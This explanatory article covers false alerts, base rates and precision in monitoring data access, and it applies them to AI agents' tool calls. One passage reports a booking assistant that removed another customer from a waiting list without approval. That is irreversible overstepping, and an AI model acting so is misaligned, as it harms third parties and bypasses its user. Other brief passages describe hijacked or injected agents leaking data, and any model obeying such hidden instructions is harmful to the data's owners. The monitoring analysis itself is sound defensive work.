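# Alert base rates and the monitoring of AI agents' data access

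## What data-access alerts are and who they watch

A data-access alert is a message that monitoring software sends to security staff when a use of files or databases appears to involve accessing or transferring data beyond what the organisation authorised. Such misuse is rare and innocent use is constant, so a detector that wrongly flags only a small share of innocent uses can still raise many more false alerts than true ones. Security researchers have known this about monitoring networks and employees since at least 2000. The problem now takes a new form because organisations let AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by operating other software) read the same files as their staff.

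### From a file read to a decision

When a claims handler at an insurance company opens a customer's medical report at 19:10, the file server checks that her account has permission to read the folder, lets her open the report and adds a line to its log. Scarfone and Souppaya (2023), in *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), define a log as a record of events, and an event as an "observable occurrence in a computing asset". Slides by SRI, the research institute that developed an early detector called NIDES, list the usual fields of such a record: who acted and from where, the action, the object, any error code, the computing resources used and the time. The handler's line therefore shows her user name, her laptop, the word "read", the report's name, no error code and the time, but not her reason for opening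 the report.

A detector, a program that runs over the log, then classifies the event as suspicious or not. The event here is a single file read, but other detectors classify a user's whole day or an AI agent's complete run, from request to result. What an error rate means depends on which unit the detector classifies. Suppose the handler reads 200 files a day, all innocently, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of innocent events. On average, she sets off two false alerts a day if each file read is an event, but only one every hundred working days if each day is an event.

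On this evening the detector flags the read because she seldom works so late and has never opened this customer's file before. Scarfone and Mell (2012), in *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS) (Draft)*, describe an alert as a notification to administrators, which may be an email or a message on the system's screen and typically contains only basic information. (NIST later retired that draft, and the final version is its *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), but the draft's terms are the ordinary ones.) Because the alert gives so little detail, the analyst on duty has to check the handler's other reads that evening, the claims on her list, and whether the report went anywhere afterwards. He may learn from her manager that she was covering for a sick colleague, and close the alert. Or he may find that she forwarded the report to a private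 address, in which case he suspends her account and opens an investigation.

### Four outcomes

An analyst who knew which file reads were misuse could sort every read into one of four groups. Misuse that raises an alert is a true positive, and misuse that doesn't is a false negative, or miss. An innocent read that raises an alert is a false positive, and one that doesn't is a true negative. As an invented example, suppose the insurer's staff make 10,010 file reads in a week and ten of them are misuse.

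| File reads in one week | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 9 (true positives) | 1 (false negative) | 10 |
| Innocent | 100 (false positives) | 9,900 (true negatives) | 10,000 |
| Total | 109 | 9,901 | 10,010 |

This is a good detector. It raises an alert on nine of the ten misuses, so its detection rate is 90% and its miss rate is 10%. It also raises an alert on 100 of the 10,000 innocent reads, a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate is easy to misread as the share of alerts that are false, which is about 92% (100 of the week's 109 alerts). Both percentages count the same 100 false alerts, but the 1% is out of all innocent reads and the 92% is out of all alerts.

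Axelsson's 2000 article *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* gives the two separate names. The "false alarm rate" is the share of innocent events that raise an alarm. The "Bayesian detection rate" is the share of alarms that are true, which most people now call precision. It is named after Bayes' theorem, the formula that links the two. In the insurer's week, the Bayesian detection rate is nine in 109, or about 8%.

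Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. The detector classifies 9,909 of the 10,010 reads correctly, or 99.0%. A program that never raised an alert would be worthless, yet it would classify 10,000 of them correctly, or 99.9%.

Nobody at the insurer sees the whole table. The analyst sees the 109 alerts and has to find out which nine are true. The missed misuse is among the 9,901 reads that no one looks at, and it comes to light, if at all, through a complaint or a leak. An organisation can measure its false positives by checking its alerts, but it can usually only guess how much misuse it has missed.

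Scarfone and Mell hold that no system can eliminate both false positives and missed detections, and that in most cases a setting that reduces one increases the other. They write that many organisations accept more false positives in order to miss less, so their analysts spend more time telling real alerts from false ones.

### Known patterns and departures from normal

Detectors find suspicious events in two main ways. The simpler is to compare each record with a list of known patterns of trouble, called signatures. Scarfone and Mell's examples include an email with an attachment named "freepics.exe", which is a mark of one known piece of malware, and an operating-system log entry with the status code 645, which means that someone has switched off the machine's auditing. A signature is quick to check, and an analyst can see at once why it raised an alert. But a small change can defeat it,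 such as renaming the attachment "freepics2.exe". The software also compares one record at a time without keeping track of earlier ones, so it cannot detect an attack made up of many events that each look harmless.

Anomaly detection software watches ordinary activity for days or weeks, builds a profile of what is normal for a user, a machine or a network, and then flags large departures from that profile. The insurer's detector must have flagged the handler this way, because no list of known attacks would include a claims handler opening a claim. The method is attractive because it can find misuse that nobody anticipated.

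The weaknesses of anomaly detection come from its profile of normal activity. Scarfone and Mell describe a maintenance job that moves large files once a month. If the training period misses that job, the next run looks like a serious deviation and sets off an alert. A fixed profile also goes out of date as work changes. A profile that adjusts itself stays current, but an attacker who starts with very small amounts of activity and increases them slowly can get that activity accepted as normal. Scarfone and Mell add that anomaly detectors often produce many false positives, especially where activity is varied or changing, and that analysts often struggle to work out why an alert appeared.

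Some writers call signature detection "misuse detection". Scarfone and Mell avoid the phrase because it suggests that only signatures can find misuse. Most products combine detection methods. Data loss prevention (DLP) tools also inspect the content itself to detect sensitive material, and they log, warn about or block its movement.

### Outsiders and insiders

Intrusion detection developed in response to several kinds of adversary. Axelsson lists outsiders who run ready-made attack scripts, attackers who work under a legitimate user's identity, for example with a stolen password, and insiders who abuse their own legitimate privileges. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses "insider" very broadly, to mean anyone who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources, including contractors and repair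 staff. For counting misuse, it is more useful to define an insider narrowly, as a person who misuses access that the organisation legitimately gave them.

An outsider has to get past access controls, and the attempt tends to leave traces, such as a run of failed logins, a known exploit, or a machine whose auditing has stopped. Detection signatures exist for traces like these. A thief with a stolen password leaves fewer traces because the system treats him as the password's owner, but he does not know the owner's habits and is likely to depart from them.

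An insider who misuses data doesn't have to bypass any access control. If two claims handlers open the same medical report, one to settle the claim and the other to sell the contents, their log entries differ only in name and time. The server permitted both reads and recorded no error, so a signature has nothing to match. Any evidence must come from many events taken together, such as a handler opening far more reports than their caseload explains, or from what happens to the data afterwards. Catching insiders therefore depends mostly on anomaly detection. Axelsson rightly says it promises to catch abuses of legitimate privilege that are hard to write into a policy, but this leaves the hardest cases to the method most prone to false positives. For example, an honest handler who takes over a colleague's caseload also opens far more reports than usual.

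### AI agents and tool calls

AI agents do not fit neatly into these categories. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with five partners in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent as a system built around an AI model, usually a large language model, with tools, data sources, memory and some way of planning. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to use, an agent acts on other systems and is designed to do so without continuous human intervention.

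The model reaches data only through tool calls, each of which is a single request to a piece of software, such as to read a document, run a query or fetch a web page. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes how this works under MCP, a widely used open standard for connecting models to tools. The user talks to a host application that contains the model. The model interprets the user's request and produces a tool call, which a client inside the host passes to a server. The server operates the outside system and returns the result. In the paper's example, a user asks for a flight from London to New York, and the server offers separate tools for searching flights, choosing seats, reserving and paying.

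At the insurer, the handler might ask an agent to summarise all open claims from last month's storm. The agent calls a search tool to list the claims, then calls another tool to open and read each one. The result of each call is added to the text the model uses to produce the next call. Errico and colleagues, who work at companies that sell security and agent software, point out that no one can determine the sequence of calls beforehand. They think this makes agents useful, because people want an agent to try another way when it meets an error. One short sentence from a user can therefore leave the analyst with a long series of log records for calls that no person individually chose.

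The name in those records depends on how the agent was set up, and it is often the user's. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the institute's identity specialists, says it has quickly become common for people to give agents their own passwords, and warns that an agent running under a local user account can impersonate the user. An analyst reading the log then cannot tell whether a claims handler or her agent opened a claim. Other agents use a long-lived key to a service, which does not prove who is using it and usually gives access to much more than the task requires. The post argues that each agent should have its own identity and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates it.

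That advice is not yet settled practice. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) that would let access systems distinguish agents from humans and link each logged action to the agent that took it. How to handle an agent that acts "on behalf of" someone is still one of the paper's questions for public comment. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's new term for AI), still lists the project as soliciting comments.

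Like an insider, an agent works from inside with access that someone gave it, whichever identity it uses. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent with broad rights over contracts and payments. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent relies on and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. No alert appears, and the audit log looks legitimate, because a trusted agent carried out every action. The case is hypothetical, but it relies only on what the two handlers already showed about permitted access.

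### What counts as misuse

Permission is what the computer allows, while authorisation is what the organisation, or the user who set the task, agreed to. The handler who sells a medical report had permission to open it but no authorisation to sell it. Her colleague who mistypes an address and mails the report to a stranger has also moved data without authorisation. CISA counts such accidents as insider threats, along with deliberate theft.

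The same definition applies to an agent without requiring a theory of its motives. Suppose the agent summarising storm claims also pulls the claimants' medical histories, because they are in the same database and might help. Errico and colleagues call such an agent an inadvertent adversary. Its tool calls are well formed and break none of the policies that the system enforces, but they expose data that the task did not call for. An agent also misuses data if it copies the histories to a stranger because of instructions hidden in a claimant's email. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a real case that ABC News had reported. An AI assistant booking gym classes for its user reserved them further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not undo it.

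This broad definition covers both a thief and an AI agent that oversteps while trying to help. That would be a serious fault if the definition were used to decide whom to punish. It matters little for counting alerts, because the log doesn't record motives and a leak harms the customer whether or not anyone intended it.

A more awkward problem is that the definition assumes somebody can say what the user authorised. Employees usually have a job description and a policy that analysts can check, but agents often work from goals that the user has only half specified. Booth and colleagues ask how to set the least access an agent needs when its actions are not fully predictable. If the handler's whole instruction was "deal with the storm claims", two careful analysts may disagree about whether the agent was authorised to read the medical histories, and one would then count the alert as a true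 positive while the other counted it as a false positive.

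## How rarity limits what an alert can tell

At the insurer, 92% of the week's alerts were false, even though the detector was good, because only about 1 in 1,000 events was misuse. This share of misuse among all events, whether or not they trigger an alert, is the base rate. Bayes' theorem shows how precision depends on the base rate and the detector's error rates, and how fast precision falls as misuse becomes rarer.

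### From error rates to precision

Suppose staff make N file reads, and write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate. Then N × b of the reads are misuse, and the detector flags N × b × d of them. The other N × (1 − b) reads are innocent, and the detector flags N × (1 − b) × f of those. Precision is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts, and N cancels out:

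precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

A developer can measure d by running the detector on known misuse, and f by running it on innocent activity. The analyst wants to know the chance that a particular alert is misuse, and calculating that also requires b. The table applies the formula to a million file reads and a detector like the insurer's, with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

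| Base rate (per file read) | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |

In each row, the same detector checks a million reads, nearly all of them innocent. It therefore raises about 10,000 false alerts each time, while the number of true alerts falls tenfold from one row to the next.

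When misuse is rare, catching more of it barely raises precision. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a detector that missed nothing would raise 100 true alerts instead of 90, and precision would go from 0.9% to 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1%, with detection still at 90%, would remove nine in ten false alerts and raise precision to about 8%.

The formula also works for reads that raise no alert. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, about one unflagged read in 9,900 is misuse. Axelsson calls this the base-rate fallacy in reverse: when intrusions are rare, no alarm almost always means no intrusion, whatever the detector's error rates. This is little evidence that the detector is good, since the same would be true of a detector that never raised an alarm.

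### The odds form

The same result is easier to use as odds, the ratio of misuse to innocent events. Dividing the true alerts by the false ones gives (b × d) / ((1 − b) × f), which splits into two factors:

odds of misuse after an alert = (d / f) × odds of misuse before it

The factor d / f, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more often the detector flags a misuse event than an innocent one. For the insurer, it is 90% divided by 1%, or 90. The insurer had ten misuse reads to 10,000 innocent ones, so the odds of misuse before an alert were 1 to 1,000. Multiplying by 90 gives odds of 9 to 100 after an alert, which matches the nine true and 100 false alerts in the insurer's table.

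The odds form of Bayes' rule separates the detector's quality from the rarity of what it detects. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) uses this formula to explain the prosecutor's fallacy, the mistake of ignoring that rarity and concluding from a tiny false-positive rate that a flagged person is probably guilty. If the base rate is much smaller than the false-positive rate, most flagged people are innocent, however small both rates are.

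Rearranging the formula gives the likelihood ratio a detector needs to reach a chosen precision. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) does this for tools that US courts use to predict which defendants will commit a violent offence before trial. At a base rate of 1%, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of 99 for half its flags to be right and 891 for nine in ten. The same bound applies to any way of sorting cases into flagged and unflagged, including human judgement. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a precision of 50% requires a likelihood ratio of 99,999. Even a detector that caught all misuse would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 or lower to reach that ratio.

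Pollanen also proves that recalibration cannot overcome this limit. Recalibrating a detector means rescaling its scores to match observed frequencies, for instance by changing a "risk of 92" to a "probability of 8%". The new number is more accurate, but as long as the events keep their order, every threshold separates the same events as before and the likelihood ratio does not change.

New evidence can change the odds of misuse. Suppose the analyst finds that the handler forwarded the report to a private address, and that this is 100 times as common among flagged misuse as among flagged innocent reads. The odds rise from 9:100 to 9:1, a probability of 90%. The comparison has to be among flagged reads because two signs of misuse often have the same innocent cause. For example, a handler covering for a sick colleague works late and also opens unfamiliar files. Once the detector has flagged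 her for working late, the unfamiliar files add much less evidence than their likelihood ratio across all reads suggests.

### Axelsson's calculation

Axelsson introduced the problem using a medical test as an example. The test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, a result that he said surprised him too.

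Axelsson then imagined a small computer site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. It produces about 1,000,000 audit records a day and has one security officer, who probably has other duties. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records on average, a figure he estimated from an earlier study of the traces intrusions leave in system logs. Twenty records in a million therefore belong to intrusions, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

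A detector that catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 has a likelihood ratio of 100,000. If the odds of an intrusion are about 2 to 100,000, an alarm raises them to 2 to 1, so 66% of alarms are true. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the share is still 58%. But if the false-positive rate is 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are true, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor for an intrusion detector is its ability to suppress false alarms, not to recognise intrusions.

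How near did the detectors of his day come to 1 in 100,000? Axelsson compared three sets of published results, and took the most flattering figure wherever a study gave a range:

- Helman and Liepins had tested two anomaly detectors. Their false-positive rates were all at least ten times too high.
- Lincoln Laboratory had tested signature-based detectors for the US defence research agency DARPA, on simulated traffic. The best entrant came close to the requirement, but others had rates at least ten times higher than its own.
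- Warrender and colleagues had tested several methods on records of the requests that programs make to the operating system, most of them from working machines. Two of the methods came close, and one almost met the requirement.

Several detectors had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high. At Axelsson's base rate, between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would be true. Even the good results had to be interpreted with caution. In the DARPA test, detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new, but false-positive rates did not rise. Axelsson suspected that false-positive rates had not risen because the testers had varied the attacks but not the innocent traffic, so the test did not measure how the detectors would handle unfamiliar innocent activity. He could not check this because US export restrictions prevented him from getting the data.

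He acknowledged weaknesses in his argument. The base rate was a guess, and he called for measurements to replace it. He treated all intrusions as one kind, though some are much harder to detect than others. He conceded that his scenario fits some anomaly detection badly, since someone working under a stolen identity may leave far more than ten records. He also wrote that proving detectors cannot meet the standard would take as much work as showing that they can.

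*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a later study, by Yang and colleagues, of a real security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them were true attacks, or roughly two to 13 a day. This is far below Axelsson's 2%, but the figure depends on which alerts count as true. Another 27% were attempted attacks that did not succeed, and 49% were correct matches on activity that had a business reason. An organisation that wants to know about failed attempts would put the precision of the same queue at 27%. The detection rules worked as written for the 49%, so making them more accurate would not remove those alerts.

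### Reads, days and packets

Base rates and false-positive rates are meaningful only when the unit they count is specified. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the first version of his article, Axelsson (1999) explicitly groups the million daily records into 100,000 events of ten records each. A false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 events therefore means one false alarm a day, while the same rate per record would mean ten.

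His base rate stays the same after regrouping only because each intrusion exactly fills one event, and regrouping usually changes it. Suppose 100 claims handlers each read 200 files a day for 50 working days, which makes a million reads and 5,000 user-days. One handler steals 50 reports. The base rate per read is 1 in 20,000. The base rate per user-day is 1 in 5,000 if she takes all the reports in one day, but 1 in 500 if she takes five a day for ten days.

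The error rates change even more. Suppose the insurer keeps its detector, with a 1% false-positive rate per read, but now flags a whole day if any read in it raises an alert. If the errors are independent, an innocent day of 200 reads has only a 13% chance of passing without an alert, so the false-positive rate per user-day is 87%. An alert then gives almost no information about whether the day was innocent.

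Grouping can also make alerts much better. Suppose the insurer flags only days with at least ten suspicious reads. An innocent day has two on average and, if the errors are independent, reaches ten about once in 25,000 days. A day on which a handler steals 50 reports would have about 45 suspicious reads from the thefts alone. Over the 5,000 user-days, the insurer could expect one true alert and a one-in-five chance of a false one. But a thief who takes five reports a day would usually stay below ten and go undetected. The errors also aren't really independent, because an honest handler who takes over a colleague's caseload opens dozens of unfamiliar files in one day, and they all look suspicious. The true rate of false alarms would therefore be well above 1 in 25,000, and only a trial on the insurer's own logs could measure it.

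*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) re-examines Axelsson's argument and shows how much the number of false alarms depends on the unit a detector checks. Erbacher started from a campus network that was measured receiving 2.5 terabytes of data a day in 2011. At about 870 bytes a packet (the small block in which networks carry data), that is nearly 120 million packets an hour. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.37% of them, a rate he took from a published detector, would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst handled 12 alerts an hour, the site would need almost 37,000 analysts on duty at any time.

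No organisation works like that, and the figure is best read as an argument against judging packets one by one. An innocent download consists of thousands of packets, and an analyst who has cleared it doesn't examine each one. Erbacher accepts that the problem is smaller when detectors judge whole sessions, but thinks it still needs analysis. His broader observation applies to both packets and sessions. Most of the machine-learning detectors he reviewed still had false-positive rates of around 1 in 100, and only rare exceptions reached 1 in 1,000, while the volume of data had grown enormously since 2000.

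Erbacher also found that researchers define "false alarm rate" differently. Some, like Axelsson, mean the share of innocent events that raise an alarm. Others mean the share of alarms that are false, the miss rate, or the average of the false-positive and miss rates. One survey listed such figures side by side as if they measured the same thing.

### Why accuracy and ROC curves can flatter

Overall accuracy is a poor guide, and Erbacher attributes this to true negatives. They have no value to the analyst, but each one counts as much toward accuracy as a caught attack, and there are vastly more of them.

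A detector's accuracy can barely change even when it misses many more malicious cases. In an experiment reported in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) trained a detector of malicious Android apps on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app markets, then repeated the experiment with malicious apps from Google Play. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, but the share of malicious apps caught fell from 96% to 85%. In the first test, the detector had partly learned to tell the app stores apart.

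Researchers often use a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve instead. Most detectors give each event a score and raise an alert above some threshold. As the threshold falls, both the detection rate and the false-positive rate rise, and the curve plots one against the other. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen misuse event scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. The area is 0.5 for a detector that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one.

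This curve does not show the base rate, so it is useful for comparing detectors but cannot, on its own, predict what share of their alerts will be true. Pollanen gives the example of a tool with an area under the curve of 0.70, whose precision is about 70% if half of all cases are positive but about 10% if only 3% are. Arp and colleagues describe a detector that catches 99% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, which puts it very near the ideal corner of the plot. With one attack for every 100 innocent events, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones.

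A precision-recall curve shows the problem by plotting precision against recall, another name for the detection rate. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, recommend it when innocent cases far outnumber the rest, because people looking at an ROC plot tend to misjudge what a small false-positive rate means. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show that, despite common belief, the area under this curve is not generally a better score for choosing between models in such cases. They also show that it can favor improvements for groups in which positive cases are more common. The insurer might then choose a detector that works well in one department with frequent misuse and badly everywhere else. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because an organisation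 can use ROC areas to compare detectors and still need precision, at the threshold it will use, to know what share of the alerts its analysts review will be real.

Precision can also make a detector look better than it is if misuse is more common in the test than in real use. The insurer's detector would have a precision of 99% in a test with equal numbers of misuse and innocent reads, but it has a precision of 8% in the office, where 1 read in 1,000 is misuse. The remedy is to measure the detection rate and false-positive rate and put them into the formula with a realistic base rate. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) did this for AI agents in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. They found that if 2% of sessions were attacks, a detector with an ROC area of 0.879 would be right in under 8% of its alerts.

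Even that calculation assumes that the innocent events in the test resemble those in daily use. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary innocent sessions but 39% of harder ones, so at the same 2% base rate its precision was 12% with the ordinary sessions and 4% with the harder ones. A false-positive rate is an average over a particular mix of innocent work. If the insurer tests its detector on quiet weeks and then uses it during a storm, when everyone works late on unfamiliar claims, the rate will rise even though the detector hasn't changed.

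### From a balanced test to live commands

Stamp (2022) encountered the gap between testing and daily use in his own study, *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*. Attackers often "live off the land" by using programs already on a Windows computer, such as a certificate tool that can also download files. Their commands run through legitimate software, as an insider's file reads do. Stamp trained models to recognise abuse of 16 such programs. Because malicious examples were scarce, he generated artificial ones to balance the data.

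In testing, the models had an average precision of 99.8% and an average detection rate of 99%. He then ran 83 malicious commands in a virtual machine, some of them from the training data. The models flagged all 83, while Windows Defender caught eight. When he ran the models on a live stream of commands from many client machines, they produced far more false positives than he had expected, which he attributed to the base-rate fallacy.

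Stamp gives no count, but a rough calculation helps explain the surprise. If the test data were evenly balanced, his averages imply a false-positive rate of about 0.24%, or 2,400 false alerts for every million innocent commands. The rate per command may have been higher still, because the models score each word or symbol separately and give the command the highest of those scores. If the test figures are for single words, as the description of the training data suggests, each word in a long innocent command was another chance for a false alert.

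A newer detector for the same kind of attack, described in *SENTINEL* (2026), caught 81.8% of malicious commands at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 69.7% for BERT, a standard language model. The new detector's likelihood ratio is therefore about 800. If one command in 10,000 were malicious, about 8% of its alerts would be true. At one in 100,000, under 1% would be. At a looser threshold, the detector flags roughly 5% of harmless commands, which the paper estimates would produce thousands of alerts a day at a large company. These results come from a validation set, and nobody has yet confirmed them on a company's live data.

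### When a mostly false alert is worth acting on

Whether alerts with a precision of 8%, or even 0.09%, are useful depends on what the organisation does with an alert and what it loses by ignoring one.

Let p be the probability that an alert is misuse. Acting on a false alert has some cost, F. Ignoring a true one costs M, the loss that acting would have prevented, less the expense of acting. On average, ignoring the alert costs p × M, and acting on it costs (1 − p) × F. Acting is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or:

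p / (1 − p) > F / M

An alert is worth acting on when the odds of misuse exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. If an analyst's check costs the insurer £25 and a leak it could have stopped costs £50,000, the odds need only exceed 1 to 2,000, a precision of 0.05%. Every row of the table exceeds this threshold, even the last, where more than 99.9% of alerts are false.

Now suppose the insurer responds by suspending the handler's account at once, and a wrongful suspension costs £5,000 in lost work and bad feeling. The odds that an alert is correct must then exceed 1 to 10, a precision of about 9%. At a base rate of 1 in 100 the alerts still meet that threshold easily, but at 1 in 1,000 they just miss it. The same alert can therefore justify checking the log but not suspending the account. In Pollanen's field, a false alarm can deprive a person of liberty. With a likelihood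 ratio of 4 and a base rate of 3%, courts would detain nine people to prevent one violent offence. He uses 50% precision as a familiar benchmark but says it is not a fixed rule for every decision.

*One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector for malicious Python packages whose setting depended on the work of checking alerts and the harm a missed attack could do. For the maintainers of PyPI, the public index of Python packages, it ran at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and raised about two true and two false alarms a day. A large software company wanted to monitor only the 584 packages that its products used, so the researchers chose a much looser setting, which had a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-positive rate in earlier tests. Over 37 days it raised 46 alerts, all false because no attack occurred, so its precision was zero. Checking them took an engineer only a few minutes a day,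 which is worthwhile if a real attack would be expensive. The trial could not establish whether the detector would have caught one.

When an organisation chooses a threshold, it should apply the rule to the alerts that a looser setting adds, not to the average for all alerts. Suppose a stricter setting at the insurer would detect 80% of misuse at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the looser setting detects 90% at a rate of 1%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the looser setting adds 100 true alerts and about 9,000 false ones per million reads. The added alerts have a precision of only 1.1%, though the average for all alerts is 8%. If each alert led to a formal interview that was worthwhile only above 5%, an insurer that relied on the average would choose the looser setting and hold thousands of interviews that were not worthwhile.

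The rule also assumes that analysts have time to check every alert that passes. In the last row of the table, the insurer would have to check about 10,000 alerts to find nine misuses, which would take more than 830 hours at Erbacher's rate of 12 an hour. At £25 each, the checks would still cost less than the nine leaks. But if the insurer's analysts have only 100 hours, they can check 1,200 alerts and would find about one misuse if they picked at random. Checking a false alarm can then mean leaving a better alert unread, so the insurer has to rank its alerts or raise its threshold.

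Axelsson thought low precision ruins a detector for a different reason. He believed that a security officer who sees mostly false alarms soon learns to ignore all alarms, even when there are few enough to investigate. An alert may justify a £25 check under the cost rule, but that doesn't help if the analyst closes the alert without looking.

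## How often insiders misuse data and how well they are detected

The insurer's base rates are fictional. Real ones are hard to find because most published figures compare insider cases with something other than the number of employees or accesses, and no figure includes undetected cases.

### Shares of breaches and counts of alerts

The best-known current figure comes from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, in which insiders abusing their access account for 3% of breaches. Verizon calls this pattern privilege misuse, and its share was 7% in the 2025 edition and 8% in the 2024 edition. Verizon, a US telecoms company, gathers cases every year from almost a hundred contributors, including forensics firms, police forces and insurers. The 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 security incidents, including over 22,000 breaches, in which investigators confirmed that an unauthorised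 party obtained data.

Three per cent of 22,000 breaches is about 660 cases. A base rate per employee would require dividing that by everyone who could have become a case, including staff at organisations that had no breach, and case files don't contain that total. A surge in outside attacks could by itself explain the drop from 8% to 3%, since eight insider cases are 8% of 100 breaches but 3% of 267. The drop therefore doesn't show that employees have become more honest. Over the same three editions, system intrusion, the pattern that includes ransomware attacks, grew from 36% to 61% of breaches.

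Other summaries use the share of breaches in which someone inside the organisation was responsible. Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) puts it at 12% overall, including accidents. By industry, Verizon gives 22% in education, 19% in healthcare, 12% in finance and 5% in manufacturing. Because these are shares of breaches, a hospital and a factory with equally careful staff could differ this much if outsiders attacked the factory more often. Verizon warns that reporting rules also vary between industries.

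Convenience was the motive in 60% of insider misuse and financial gain in 33%, according to SpyCloud's *Top Takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). Verizon gives the example of an employee who emails company data to a personal account to work from home. This mix of motives complicates any calculation of precision, because the base rate and the detection rate have to describe the same kind of misuse, and a detector that catches most spies may catch few employees who email files to themselves.

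Hospitals come closer to counting misuse of individual records. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* describes a large academic medical centre whose monitoring system flagged 444 employees between January and July 2018. All were medical professionals who had opened, without permission, the record of a patient they were not treating. Calculating a base rate would also require the number of staff or record openings over those seven months. Using invented numbers for illustration, if the centre had 5,000 medical staff, the system would have flagged 9% of them. If those staff opened 20 million records, and each of the 444 opened one improperly, the rate would be about 1 in 45,000 openings. The same count can therefore seem worrying or reassuring, depending on the denominator.

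Verizon does include one per-employee rate. A contributor that monitors almost 270,000 work computers found that about 1 in 500 employees had used one to open compromising material, such as extremist content. Verizon is concerned that criminals could blackmail these employees into helping them. The figure measures a risk factor for data misuse, not misuse itself, so it cannot serve as the base rate in the precision formula.

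### Misuse that nobody investigates

An organisation usually learns of misuse by investigating alerts, so the number of cases it finds depends on how well its detector works as well as how often its staff misuse data. Suppose the insurer's analysts find nine misuses among a week's 109 alerts. If the detector catches 90% of misuse, there were ten cases in all. If it catches only 10%, there were ninety, but the alerts would be almost the same, with nine true and 99 false. The analysts therefore cannot tell from the alerts whether there were ten cases or ninety.

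Ordinary monitoring probably misses a good deal of misuse. Verizon recommends reviewing recent activity whenever someone with access to the most sensitive data resigns or is dismissed, and reports that this simple check has caught numerous breaches in its dataset. But if the insurer reviews only departing employees, they will account for most of the misuse in its records, whether or not they commit most of it.

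Researchers face the same difficulty when they test a detector on a working company's data, because they don't know which employees have misused data. In *Methods and Metrics for Evaluating Analytic Insider Threat Tools*, Greitzer and Ferryman (2013) suggest mixing the 50 people whom the tool ranks as most suspicious with 50 drawn at random from everyone else, removing the names, and asking a panel of experts who deserves attention. In their hypothetical example, the experts pick 24 of the tool's 50 and one of the random 50. The tool therefore finds people of interest 24 times as often as a random draw does, which they call an enrichment ratio of 24.

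The shuffled list stops the experts from just agreeing with the tool. But the method depends on finding at least one case in the random half, which is unlikely for real insiders. Greitzer and Ferryman assume elsewhere, without claiming to have measured it, that between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 10,000 people are real cases. Even at 1 in 2,000, a random sample of 50 people would include a case only about 2.5% of the time. The panel can instead measure how well the tool finds people who look suspicious to experts, many of whom will be innocent.

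### What a random audit can rule out

An organisation can estimate the base rate of misuse by investigating a random sample of accesses, whether or not they raised an alert, and this audit is informative even if it finds no misuse.

Suppose the insurer audits 3,000 randomly drawn file reads and all are innocent. If the base rate is b, each read is innocent with probability 1 − b, so all 3,000 are innocent with probability (1 − b)³⁰⁰⁰. That would almost never happen at a base rate of 1 in 100, and would happen about 5% of the time at 1 in 1,000. The insurer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 1 read in 1,000 is misuse. In general, when an audit finds no misuse, the 95% upper bound on the base rate is roughly three divided by the number of events audited.

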